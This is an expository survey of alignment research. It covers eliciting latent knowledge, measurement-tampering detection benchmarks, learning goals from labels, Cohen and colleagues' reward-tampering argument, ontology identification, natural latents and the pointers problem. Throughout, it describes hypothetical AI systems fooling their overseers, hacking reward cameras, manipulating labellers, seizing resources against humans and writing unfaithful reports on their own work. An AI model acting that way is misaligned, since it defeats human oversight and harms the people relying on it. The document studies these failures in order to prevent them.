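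Christiano and colleagues expected significant progress by the end of 2022, either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes one proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical videos. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken it. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ. But a difference shows only that the reporter is using some information besides the video, and that information might not be about whether the diamond is safe. The centre's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, treats the vault as an anomaly detection problem. The aim is to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays from those in which it only appears to.

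### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into one that researchers could study experimentally. Each example in its datasets comes with several yes-or-no measurements of the same fact. The measurements are always correct in the *trusted* examples, but in some of the *untrusted* examples they are all positive even though the true answer is no. Roger and colleagues call these cases *fake positives*. They know which examples are fake positives but withhold that information from the detection methods.

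One of the datasets consists of short Python programs. In each, a list called the vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few commands. Three checks then test whether the vault contains an object as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains one as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one fake positive, the robber removes the diamond but all three checks still pass, because a rock of the same hardness is still in the list and the protector has overwritten the code behind the other two checks.

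| Dataset | Measurements | Fact to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed name | Is the diamond still in the list? |
| Generated stories | GPT-4's predictions of what three audits would find | Did the AI in the story reach its profit target? |
| Text properties | Three questions about a rewritten text | Did the original text meet a given condition? |
| Function correctness | Between 5 and 10 tests | Is the program correct? |

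Every method starts with a language model that can predict the measurements. The main score is the probability that a method ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. As baselines, Roger and colleagues trained models only to predict the measurements, either on the trusted examples alone or on all the examples. They also trained a model on the true answers as an upper bound.

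Most of their own techniques use a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity:

- **Probing for evidence of tampering** uses examples in which the measurements disagree, which suggests that somebody tampered with some of them and missed others. The probe learns to tell these from consistent trusted examples, and may then recognise tampering that fooled every measurement.
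- **Dirtiness probing** learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- **Probing after concept erasure** removes the direction in the network's activity that separates "all measurements say yes" from the rest. It then trains a probe on the trusted examples, which has to rely on something else, possibly the truth.

In a fourth technique, *exclusion fine-tuning*, the researchers train the model to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but leave out the untrusted examples in which at least one is negative. Without those examples, training does less to encourage the model to base its prediction on signs of tampering.

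All four techniques beat the baselines on the diamond programs, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling. The main text says none came close, while the summary table says all four did. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was still far from perfect, although the ceiling was very close to perfect. Some baselines did worse than guessing on the stories, ranking fake positives above real ones. The tampering probe also clearly beat the baselines on text properties. The baselines beat the new techniques on function correctness, the dataset closest to a problem developers face in practice.

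Part of the reason may be that the models predicted individual measurements better in some datasets than in others. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, they scored 0.97 for the diamond programs, 0.92 for the stories, 0.84 for text properties and 0.77 for function correctness. A probe can't find information that a model doesn't represent. The datasets for text properties and function correctness contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious gap in realism. They also wrote the tampering into the examples, so the results don't show how well the techniques would work against an AI that had learned to tamper.

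More recent results are stronger on a related problem, detecting false statements in coding agents' reports on their own work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37%). Its detector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for a baseline, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. But a typical claim is that a certain command created a certain file, which a person can check. The vault problem is about cases nobody can check, so there are no correct labels for the hard examples.

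## Teaching a goal with labelled examples

Labels can mislead a learner even when people can check every case, because each label has its own causes. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment, illustrates this with an example. Developers want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. User1 puts various objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. The AI has to work out its goal from these presses, and later it will supply the objects itself.

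The developers have in mind a description goal that only real strawberries satisfy. But the AI could make a plastic strawberry that fools User2, or build a small robot that presses the button. Either way the button goes down, just as it does for a real strawberry. A third person with an override button for rejecting fakes would be one more person for the AI to fool or bypass.

A goal about webcam pixels would be open to the same tricks as any reward computed from a camera, so the AI needs a goal about objects. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* treats this as a separate problem. Solving it still leaves the AI with several causes to choose from:

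strawberry farm → strawberry → User1 carries it to the pedestal → strawberry on the pedestal → User2 sees it → User2 classifies it → User2 presses the button

Four concepts separate the positive examples from the negative ones quite well: "comes from a strawberry farm", "is a strawberry", "makes User2 think of a strawberry" and "makes the button go down".

### Why concepts nearer the button fit better

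Suppose User2 slips and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. Pressure on the button explains that label, but strawberries and User2's beliefs don't. If she mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one, her belief explains the label, but the presence of a strawberry doesn't, since there isn't one. Mistakes can enter at any step, and a concept can only explain what happened up to its own place in the chain.

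Information theory makes this exact. Let X be an earlier step, Y a later one and L the label. If X affects L only through Y, then

H(L | Y) ≤ H(L | X),

where H is the average uncertainty about the label that remains after learning X or Y. This is a form of the *data-processing inequality*. The two sides are equal if every strawberry leads to a press and nothing else does. Otherwise the later step can predict better, and the press itself predicts perfectly.

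### What three mistakes cost

A better fit doesn't settle the matter, because a sensible learner also prefers simple hypotheses. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, and three of them are plastic strawberries that User2 marked as positive. The "strawberry" hypothesis has to count those three as errors. With an error rate of 0.3%, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the labels is

997 ln 0.997 + 3 ln 0.003 ≈ −3.0 − 17.4 = −20.4.

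A rival that predicts every label with certainty scores 0, so "strawberry" is behind by 20.4 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms), or 29.5 bits. This means the labels are about 740 million times as probable under the rival as under "strawberry".

On a common rule for weighing simplicity, every extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest description halves its probability before any data arrive. If K is the length of that description, "strawberry" stays ahead only while

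K(rival) − K(strawberry) > 29.5 bits.

That is less than four characters of ordinary text. A model of User2's eyesight and habits would take far more, so a learner that had to build one from scratch would keep "strawberry". But an AI that works around people will probably already have a model of them. It then only has to select one of the N variables in its world-model, which takes about log₂ N bits whether the variable is "strawberry on the pedestal" or "button pressed". If both take the same number of bits, a single mistake is enough to favour "button pressed".

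| Labels | Mistakes | Cost to "strawberry" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11.4 bits |
| 1,000 | 3 | 29.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 10 | 80.8 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 3,000 | about 29,500 bits |

More data of the same quality makes the problem worse, because the penalty grows with the number of labels while the difference in complexity stays the same. In the same way, more such data favours the vault reporter that simulates a human over the direct translator.

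The switch could also come late. As Arbital points out, an AI might understand only strawberries during development and learn about User2's psychology afterwards. Tests during development would then reveal little about what the AI will do later.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explores the more hopeful possibility that a system trained on unlabelled data might already have learned the concepts people care about, so that labels would only have to pick out the right one. Wentworth put the chance of getting an aligned AI without special effort at about 10%. But the same unlabelled data could also teach the system about buttons and the people who press them.

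### Bridges, and the situations labelled as bridges

Hibbard proposed scoring a world-model instead of a picture, which requires a way to find the right variable in the model. Labelled examples are an obvious way to do this. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) examines this approach using the case of an AI that people are teaching to build bridges.

If the AI learns to classify camera images, a video of bridge-building will satisfy the classifier. The developers can add negative examples of television sets, but they can't anticipate every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

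In *model-utility learning*, the AI first learns a world-model by trying to predict well, with no goal involved. A classifier then learns from the labelled examples, taking as input the world-model's state, z, instead of the image. Such a classifier might reject a new kind of trick for the right reason, which is that nobody has physically built a bridge.

The trouble is that the labelling also took place in the world, so the world-model can represent it. That allows the following rule:

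M(z) = 1 if z is one of the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as a bridge, and 0 otherwise.

M fits every label by definition. It means the particular situations in the training set, which makes it a pointer goal. Demski stresses that it doesn't mean "whatever people would call a bridge". The developers gave examples to convey a description, but the AI learned a goal that points at the examples themselves.

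Negative examples can eliminate the reading "looks like a bridge on camera", because it sometimes disagrees with the developers' labels, but they can't eliminate M, which always agrees with them. If the developers add a television set and label it negative, M also classifies it as negative. They could contradict M only by labelling the same example both positive and negative.

It is hard to say how an agent would pursue M, since the training situations are in the past. One reader of Demski's essay gave the analogy of an AI that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that "playing the piano" means playing in a room that somebody would choose for its training. Another worried that an agent could satisfy a broader reading, "whatever causes people to include something among the examples", with something that would manipulate anyone who saw it.

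### The box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) gives a formal version of the argument for an agent that learns from rewards. This version doesn't depend on anybody making a mistake. Michael Cohen explains the paper's example in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

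Let b be the number on the box and c the number the camera sees. The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways:

- the *distal* model: r = b
- the *proximal* model: r = c

Both fit equally well as long as b = c. The Conversation's general-audience article *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* describes how the agent could test which is right by putting a piece of paper between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the number on the paper is 1, the agent receives 1, which rules out the distal model.

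The agent has run a swap test to find out what its own goal is, but it can get the answer only through the camera. The strawberry AI would be in the same position if it pressed the button with nothing on the pedestal, because it would get a positive label.

The agent now tries to keep the camera's number at 1 for as long as possible. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it eventually competes with people for the energy they need to live. Cohen doesn't expect the agent to settle for quietly hacking its reward, because its operators would notice and switch it off.

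The argument requires six assumptions, which Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* restates and defends:

| A sufficiently advanced agent… | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person | An agent that pursues its task without aiming at reward |
| weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | An agent designed to be pessimistic about what it doesn't know, or one that stays close to human behaviour |
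| has no strong bias against the proximal model | A program that has only ever seen chessboards |
| can test the two models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards, or one that has stopped learning |
| can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, given enough possible actions | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends |
| can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | None that Cohen finds likely |

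The chess program is an exception because "the world is a chessboard and winning brings reward" is a much shorter hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. A rational agent wouldn't spend any effort testing the longer one. But an agent that does useful work in the physical world needs to know about cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity.

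The interviewer asked whether developers could hold up the paper a few times in training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that this message also has to reach the agent somehow, for example through a button. The proximal model then becomes "what the camera sees, unless someone presses the button", which is a little more complex but still fits. Cohen thought it worth studying whether moves like this could make the proximal model so complex that an agent would disregard it. Repeating the same signal wouldn't achieve this, because one exception covers every use of the button.

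Turner's objection to the assumption about hypotheses is that training with rewards need not produce an agent that aims at reward. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to use the score to work out the aim of each game, and Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimising reward.

The example shows that a capable agent must learn from its score, but it seems to be weaker evidence that the agent would want a high score however it came about. People learn new games from the score too, and mostly don't want to edit the scoreboard. Cohen says people aren't interested in maximising their own reward signals because they have innate drives that a pure reinforcement learner wouldn't have. But a learner's design could matter as well. Everitt and colleagues' direct learner treats feedback as evidence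 about what its designer wants, so after holding up the paper it could conclude that it had spoiled its evidence. Cohen's argument is strongest for agents built to predict the reward they will receive and maximise it.

The exception for short-sighted agents has had some testing. In a gridworld from *MONA* (2025), an agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent can collect several rewards if it first pushes another block in front of the camera, but it has a reason to do this only if it plans ahead. *MONA* trains the agent to optimise over a short horizon and has an overseer judge how promising each action is for the future, which can reduce cheating that takes several steps. However, the agent's foresight then depends on the overseer's, and Cohen expects many developers to want agents that plan over long periods themselves.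 Even with deliberately optimistic figures, Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every very advanced agent built without attention to this argument would happen to violate one of the six assumptions.

### Staying close to the examples

One proposed fix is *conservatism*, which means learning a simple concept that accepts as few things as possible. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, a teacher accepts the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 and rejects 4, 14 and 28. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but also accepts −1 and numbers in the billions. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is narrower still, but it isn't simple, and a learner using it couldn't produce anything new.

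Narrow concepts also have some statistical support. If the teacher drew the positive examples at random from the intended concept, each would have a probability of 1/7 under the prime rule and 1/9 under the odd-number rule. The four examples together would then be (9/7)⁴, or about 2.7, times as probable under the prime rule.

With a conservative rule, developers don't have to list every danger. Suppose an AI learns to make burritos from five burritos and five other objects. If none of these examples is poisonous, a simple rule can fit them all without excluding poison. Adding a burrito that contains botulinum toxin as a negative example may still not exclude ricin. A conservative rule would stay close to the five good burritos, which contain neither toxin. A *conservative planner* would also use familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them, and could ask the user before taking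 an unusual step.

For the strawberry task, this would mean buying the same brand from the same supermarket. The AI wouldn't build a robot to press the button, because no training example involved a robot. It might not have to settle whether the goal is the strawberry or the button, if it only acted in ways that satisfied both readings.

Conservatism is worse at picking out the right concept. A boundary that has to include every positive example also includes the three plastic strawberries. Demski's M is narrower than any concept the developers could want, and "the situations labelled for this system" is a short description for an AI that knows how it was trained. Arbital also warns that a powerful optimiser could find something dangerous that still counts as conservative.

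A commenter on Arbital suggested making whatever is most probably a burrito, instead of whatever is most burrito-like. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that this was equivalent to conservatism. In his example, the positive examples are fresh burritos and the negative examples are stale ones. A rule that treats freshness as evidence of being a burrito could give its highest probability to something fresher than any real burrito.

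### Asking which concept people meant

An AI could also notice that its examples fit several concepts and ask which one is meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* illustrates this ambiguity with an old fable about a network meant to detect tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise sunshine.

Asking about borderline cases wouldn't have helped. The network would have shown people pictures of medium brightness, people would have answered "no tanks", and it would have learned that tanks require very bright sunshine. It needed to find an entirely different concept that also fitted the photographs. One possible method is to block the concept the network has learned and see whether it can learn another. A second is to generate random instances of the learned concept and check whether a program can distinguish them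 from the real positive examples. Once the AI has found the rival concept, a single question to a person can settle which one was meant, as it did in CoinRun.

The strawberry AI would have to ask its question in words, or by describing a hypothetical case in detail. If it makes a convincing plastic strawberry and shows it to User2, she will press the button, and the AI will conclude that plastic strawberries count.

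Paul Christiano replied to the article that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already predict what people would say about two competing classifications, so the main question is whether it is motivated to ask. The response was that developers can't assume this motivation if the AI learns what a "user" is and what users want by the same kind of induction.

### Judging imaginary cases

Demski suggests that people should judge the AI's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody is evaluating bridges. Their answers would finally differ from M's, because M rejects an imaginary bridge, since it isn't one of the recorded situations, while people would accept it.

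However, all the answers about imaginary cases also fit another concept, "situations that people would accept after reading a description". This matches the intended concept only if the descriptions leave out nothing important. The AI therefore has to explain its world-model in terms that people understand, which Demski acknowledges is a large problem in its own right. It is essentially the translation problem from the diamond vault.

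Cohen's essay raises the same difficulty about a related scheme, in which people rate the world that would result from an imagined sequence of actions and observations. The actions might secretly start another program that works for the agent while the observations look normal. A person who missed this would rate that world highly, and the agent would learn that a good world is one that looks good to someone who sees only the actions and observations.

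People also couldn't make enough of these judgments. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), which returns to Demski's proposals, estimates that an AI whose plans needed human approval would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned model would have to stand in for the people, and it could fail to match their judgments, just as the original classifier failed to match the meaning of "strawberry".

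### Limiting how complex the concept may become

The remaining repair leaves the 20.4-nat penalty in place. Arbital suggests telling the learning algorithm to find a simple, direct relation between the objects and the labels, one that doesn't pass through the model of User2 or the force on the button.

A limit on length alone won't achieve this. If C is the longest description allowed, the limit works only when

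K(strawberry) ≤ C < K(rival),

and no value of C satisfies that when both concepts are single variables in the world-model. The algorithm has to exclude the rival because of its place in the causal chain, so someone has to be able to read that chain in the AI's model.

Even then, the AI might rebuild the excluded concept inside "strawberry" by adding properties, such as a particular shine and arrangement of seeds, until they amounted to a model of what fools User2. The expanded concept would fit the three plastic strawberries, and experiments on User2 would support it. A limit on complexity could help by freezing the concept once the AI has learned it well enough. Other options are to make the algorithm keep everything it infers about User2 in one part of its model, or to monitor "strawberry" for properties that belong in that part.

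Arbital describes all this as difficult but not impossible, and outlines an experiment. A simulated User2 would make regular mistakes, and the learner would have ways to press the button itself. New kinds of mistake and new ways to press the button would appear only after training, to imitate an AI that becomes more capable. The learner would pass if it kept putting strawberries on the pedestal.

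## A goal of making diamonds when the physics changes

The AI with the strawberry had to work out its concept from labels. Suppose instead that developers can write the concept down exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses diamond as its example, because the amount of diamond in a region can be defined as the number of carbon atoms there covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. A *diamond maximiser* is an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It has a description goal, and the definition of diamond mentions neither a camera nor a human judge.

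But the definition is written in the terms of one theory of physics. An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things that exist according to its world-model. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding the things a goal is about in whatever model the agent has. The developers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent represents it.

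### An agent that knows only atoms

In Arbital's example, the developers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model is a list of atoms. Each has a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility of a state s is

U(s) = the number of type-6 atoms in s with bonds to exactly four other type-6 atoms.

The agent predicts the result of each action, counts the diamond and picks the action with the highest expected count. Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, and the agent considers a better model:

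1. The new model contains quantum fields, and no objects of type 6.
2. U searches each state of the new model for type-6 atoms and finds none. It returns 0 for a universe full of diamond and 0 for a universe without any.
3. If p is the probability of the new model, the expected utility of an action a is p × 0 + (1 − p) × E[U | a, atoms are basic].
4. The first term is the same for every action, so the second decides what the agent does, even if 1 − p is one in a million.

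The agent therefore bases its choices on the unlikely worlds in which atoms are basic. To fit the experiments, such a world would have to contain something like an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would try to make diamond outside the simulation, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do in our universe. In Arbital's own version, the agent can't consider a quantum model, but its choices are the same, because giving a possibility zero probability has the same effect as giving all its outcomes the same utility.

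A person would decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and carry on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and treats it as an open problem. Programming today's physics into the agent would only postpone the difficulty until the next discovery. The difficulty could also arise without new physics, because a realistic agent would think about an aeroplane's wings without modelling every atom, and it might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its physics.

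The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but it would first have to find them in its new model of physics. If its definition of a programmer also depends on carbon atoms, it won't find any programmers there either.

### De Blanc's map from new states to old ones

An *ontological crisis* occurs when an agent changes its ontology and its goal is no longer well defined. The paper that describes the problem under this name, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), also proposes a way through it. The method leaves the old utility function U₀ alone and builds a map φ, which assigns each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state o. The new utility function is then

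U₁(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) U₀(o).

To choose φ, de Blanc treats each model as a set of tables. For every action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. A second map, ψ, runs from old states to new ones. Good maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. The first condition means that translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating the result back should give what the new model predicts directly. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch small.

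De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, and the last column shows the same map applied to a different goal.

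| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would want. The value of the middle square is more arbitrary: if the old goal was square 3, the middle square is now worth about half as much as success, only because a symmetrical corridor gives no reason to match it with one neighbour over the other. The translation is also poor there. Moving right from new square 2 always leads to new square 3, but going through the old model gives square 3 a probability of only 28% and square 4 a probability of 72%.

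De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one square short of the right end, since the corridor turned out longer than expected. That would be correct if the user had wanted the agent three steps from the left wall. The old utilities (0, 0, 0, 1) don't show which the user meant, because "the right end" and "the fourth square" were the same place in the old model. The method chooses the right end because the sensor reading there is distinctive.

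The method also assumes that both models have a finite number of states, that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that someone can read both models as tables. The program found several solutions that small adjustments couldn't improve, so the new goal may depend on where the search starts. De Blanc describes the approach as ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models, which a diamond maximiser would need. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) studies mappings of this general kind and represents world-models as machines that turn inputs into outputs.

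### More of the same stuff as this sample

A commenter on Arbital's article objected that the difficulty comes from writing the definition by hand. An agent that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could repeat the process after a change in physics. For diamonds, the developers might put a diamond on the table and tell the agent to make more of whatever that is.

This resembles Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam's account of meaning. Putnam (1973) imagined Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that seems just like water but has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same there, and would correct themselves when they learned the chemistry. On this account, "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as our samples. The description "colourless, tasteless liquid" helps people recognise water but doesn't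 determine what water is.

With d for the sample and ~ for "is the same kind of stuff as", the goal counts x as diamond when

x ~ d, where d = Bind(a, s_now).

As with the rewritable reward function, it matters that the agent resolves the pointer only once. If d meant whatever is on the table at the time, swapping the stone for a lump of coal would turn the agent into a coal maximiser. Notes from the University of Washington explain that Putnam similarly kept the word "water" tied to the liquid on Earth.

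A sample diamond can still be used after a change of theory because the stone is still there. The agent can use its new physics to work out what the stone is made of, without translating "type 6". Putnam wanted people's words to keep their meaning through changes of theory in the same way. As an article in the New Statesman (2025) explains, he held that 17th-century speakers meant the same thing by "water" as 20th-century speakers did.

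The weak point is the symbol ~, because the stone shares its element and crystal structure with some things, its mixture of isotopes with others, and its history underground with still others. Carbon-14, for example, has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds. Arbital compares asking whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. People can know all the relevant facts about the chimpanzee's brain and abilities and still have to decide what they care about.

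Putnam's own definition allows for such decisions. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) described natural kinds as classes "that we regard as of explanatory importance", whose usual features some deeper mechanism holds together. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Kripke thought nature divides things into kinds independently of anyone's interests, and that Putnam did not. If Putnam was right, a jeweller and a nuclear physicist could sort the same stones differently without either being wrong. Even if the developers supply a sample, they still have to describe which similarities to it matter.

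### Natural latents

The choice would be easier if every good model of the world had to contain the same concepts. *Natural abstractions* are concepts that many different minds would converge on. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concept also exists, in some form, in another agent's model.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe, and let Λ be a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent infers but never observes directly. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

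- *Mediation*: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, looking at one part tells it nothing more about the other.
- *Redundancy*: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated pockets of gas in a sealed container. The temperature can be found by measuring either pocket, and once it is known, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one pocket give almost no further information about those in the other.

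Suppose that Alice's latent Λ_A is natural, that Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that Bob's latent Λ_B satisfies mediation. Then

Λ_A = g(Λ_B)

for some function g. In Bob's model, any information that the two parts share has to pass through Λ_B. Alice can recover Λ_A from either part, so it is shared information, and Λ_B must contain it. Λ_B may contain other things as well, but if it is also natural, each latent determines the other.

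No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. To be sure of a translation in both cases, Alice needs a latent that she can work out from either one alone.

The result also holds approximately when the two conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, and the two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails. Seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the other's majority, mostly because of coins that are almost fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

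A looser kind of natural latent is easier to look for in data. It requires three variables, each of which mediates between the other two, so Λ no longer has to be a function of the observations. A 2025 essay, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, argued that the stricter kind exists wherever the looser kind does, but its proof had a flaw. In August 2026, Lorell published a computer-checked proof that the stricter kind exists with an error at most 1,771 times as large. Others have since reduced that factor to 96, but it probably has to be much smaller for the result to be useful in practice.

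For the diamond maximiser, let X₁ and X₂ be two chips of one stone, and suppose that their crystal structure is a natural latent in the old atomic model. If a quantum model makes the same predictions about the chips and explains everything they have in common, it must also contain the crystal structure in some form, so the concept survives the change of physics.

However, the theorem doesn't specify g, so someone still has to find the crystal structure in the new model. The theorem also applies only where the two models agree, and an agent usually changes its physics because the old theory made a wrong prediction. Even small disagreements can break the guarantee. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that everyday concepts such as cars and trees will need more complicated structures built from several latents.

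The theorem also doesn't settle the question about carbon-14. If both chips contain the same unusual proportion of it, the natural latent has to include that proportion, because it is shared information too. The translation preserves both facts about the stone but doesn't determine which one the goal is about.

### Testing whether AI systems and people share concepts

Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations. The boldest version of this idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis* (2024), is that networks converge on a common statistical model of reality as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity are biased towards this conclusion. Wider networks score as more alike even when they are unrelated, and deeper ones have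 more pairs of layers to pick the best match from.

They corrected for this by mismatching images and captions at random and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. They used 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of models, giving the images to the vision model in each pair and the captions to the language model. After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall layout and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether the models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. So as language models become more capable, they agree more with vision models about which items are alike, but not about how far apart the items are.

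*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 for similarity, while trained ones scored only 0.612, so much of the apparent agreement comes from shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures can't determine what a representation is about. For example, one network might represent "diamond" and another "diamond or convincing glass", and the two would look alike on any set of images without glass.

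These studies compare AI systems with each other, but Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared 21 language models with people. They asked each model for four properties or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories, such as emotions and word associations, and checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

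The gap was much smaller when the question named the dimension. When models and people rated how strongly they associated 751 nouns with things like colour, emotion and morality, the best model scored 0.76 and people scored about 0.87. The models apparently have much of the relevant information but, unless asked for it, don't use it as people do. An agent might therefore answer questions about a concept well but apply it differently from people when it acts. The experiment didn't test actions, though, and "diamond" is more concrete than most of the words it used.

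Brain recordings gave a similarly mixed result. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) used ratings of meaning to predict how closely listeners' brain activity matched speakers'. Language models' ratings worked about as well overall as people's, but the dimensions of meaning that accounted for the match were different for the two sets of ratings.

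AI systems may also use distinctions that people have no concept for. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are more possible distinctions among a network's idealised internal states than there are finite descriptions. This shows only that such distinctions are possible; experiments would have to show whether trained models use any. If they do, researchers could locate one, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it represents.

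Developers could therefore find a variable that becomes active whenever their agent thinks about diamonds, and point the goal at that variable. They might not learn whether the variable covers carbon-14 until the agent had some to work with.

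## Pointing an AI at a person's values

A diamond maximiser needs only one concept from its designers, while an AI meant to help people needs all the concepts involved in what those people want. Some of those concepts may not refer to anything.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as an idealised agent with a world-model. Most of the variables in that model are latent: the person infers trees, cars and other people's feelings from what reaches their eyes and ears. Let X be these variables and u the function that scores them. The person chooses the action a with the highest value of

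E_H[u(X) | do(a)],

where E_H is an average over what the person's own model predicts would follow from a.

People want u(X) itself to be high, not just their estimate of it. A parent wants a child to be safe, and a forged text message saying so doesn't provide that. But u takes its inputs from the person's model, and an AI has a different model. The *pointers problem* is to work out what in the world, if anything, the variables in someone's model correspond to, and what "correspond" even means. (Natural latents are a later attempt to answer part of this.)

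### Hidden killings, strangers and ghosts

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In several of these worlds, there is a genocide in a remote country. The person gives a low rank to the few whose pictures include news reports of mass graves, but doesn't notice the killings in the others. The AI concludes that people prefer genocides to go unreported. It has learned from the person's estimate of u(X), which depends on the information they see.

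The AI could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions. That works only if the person can trace the consequences of each action and has an accurate world-model that can represent it. Someone from a premodern society, for example, might have no concept for genetic engineering.

Wentworth's second example is the happiness of people one will never meet. A person can care about strangers without thinking of them individually, because choosing between actions only requires knowing how u changes with the things those actions affect. For the same reason, none of the person's choices reveals this concern, so an AI that learned only from behaviour would miss it even if the person were perfectly rational.

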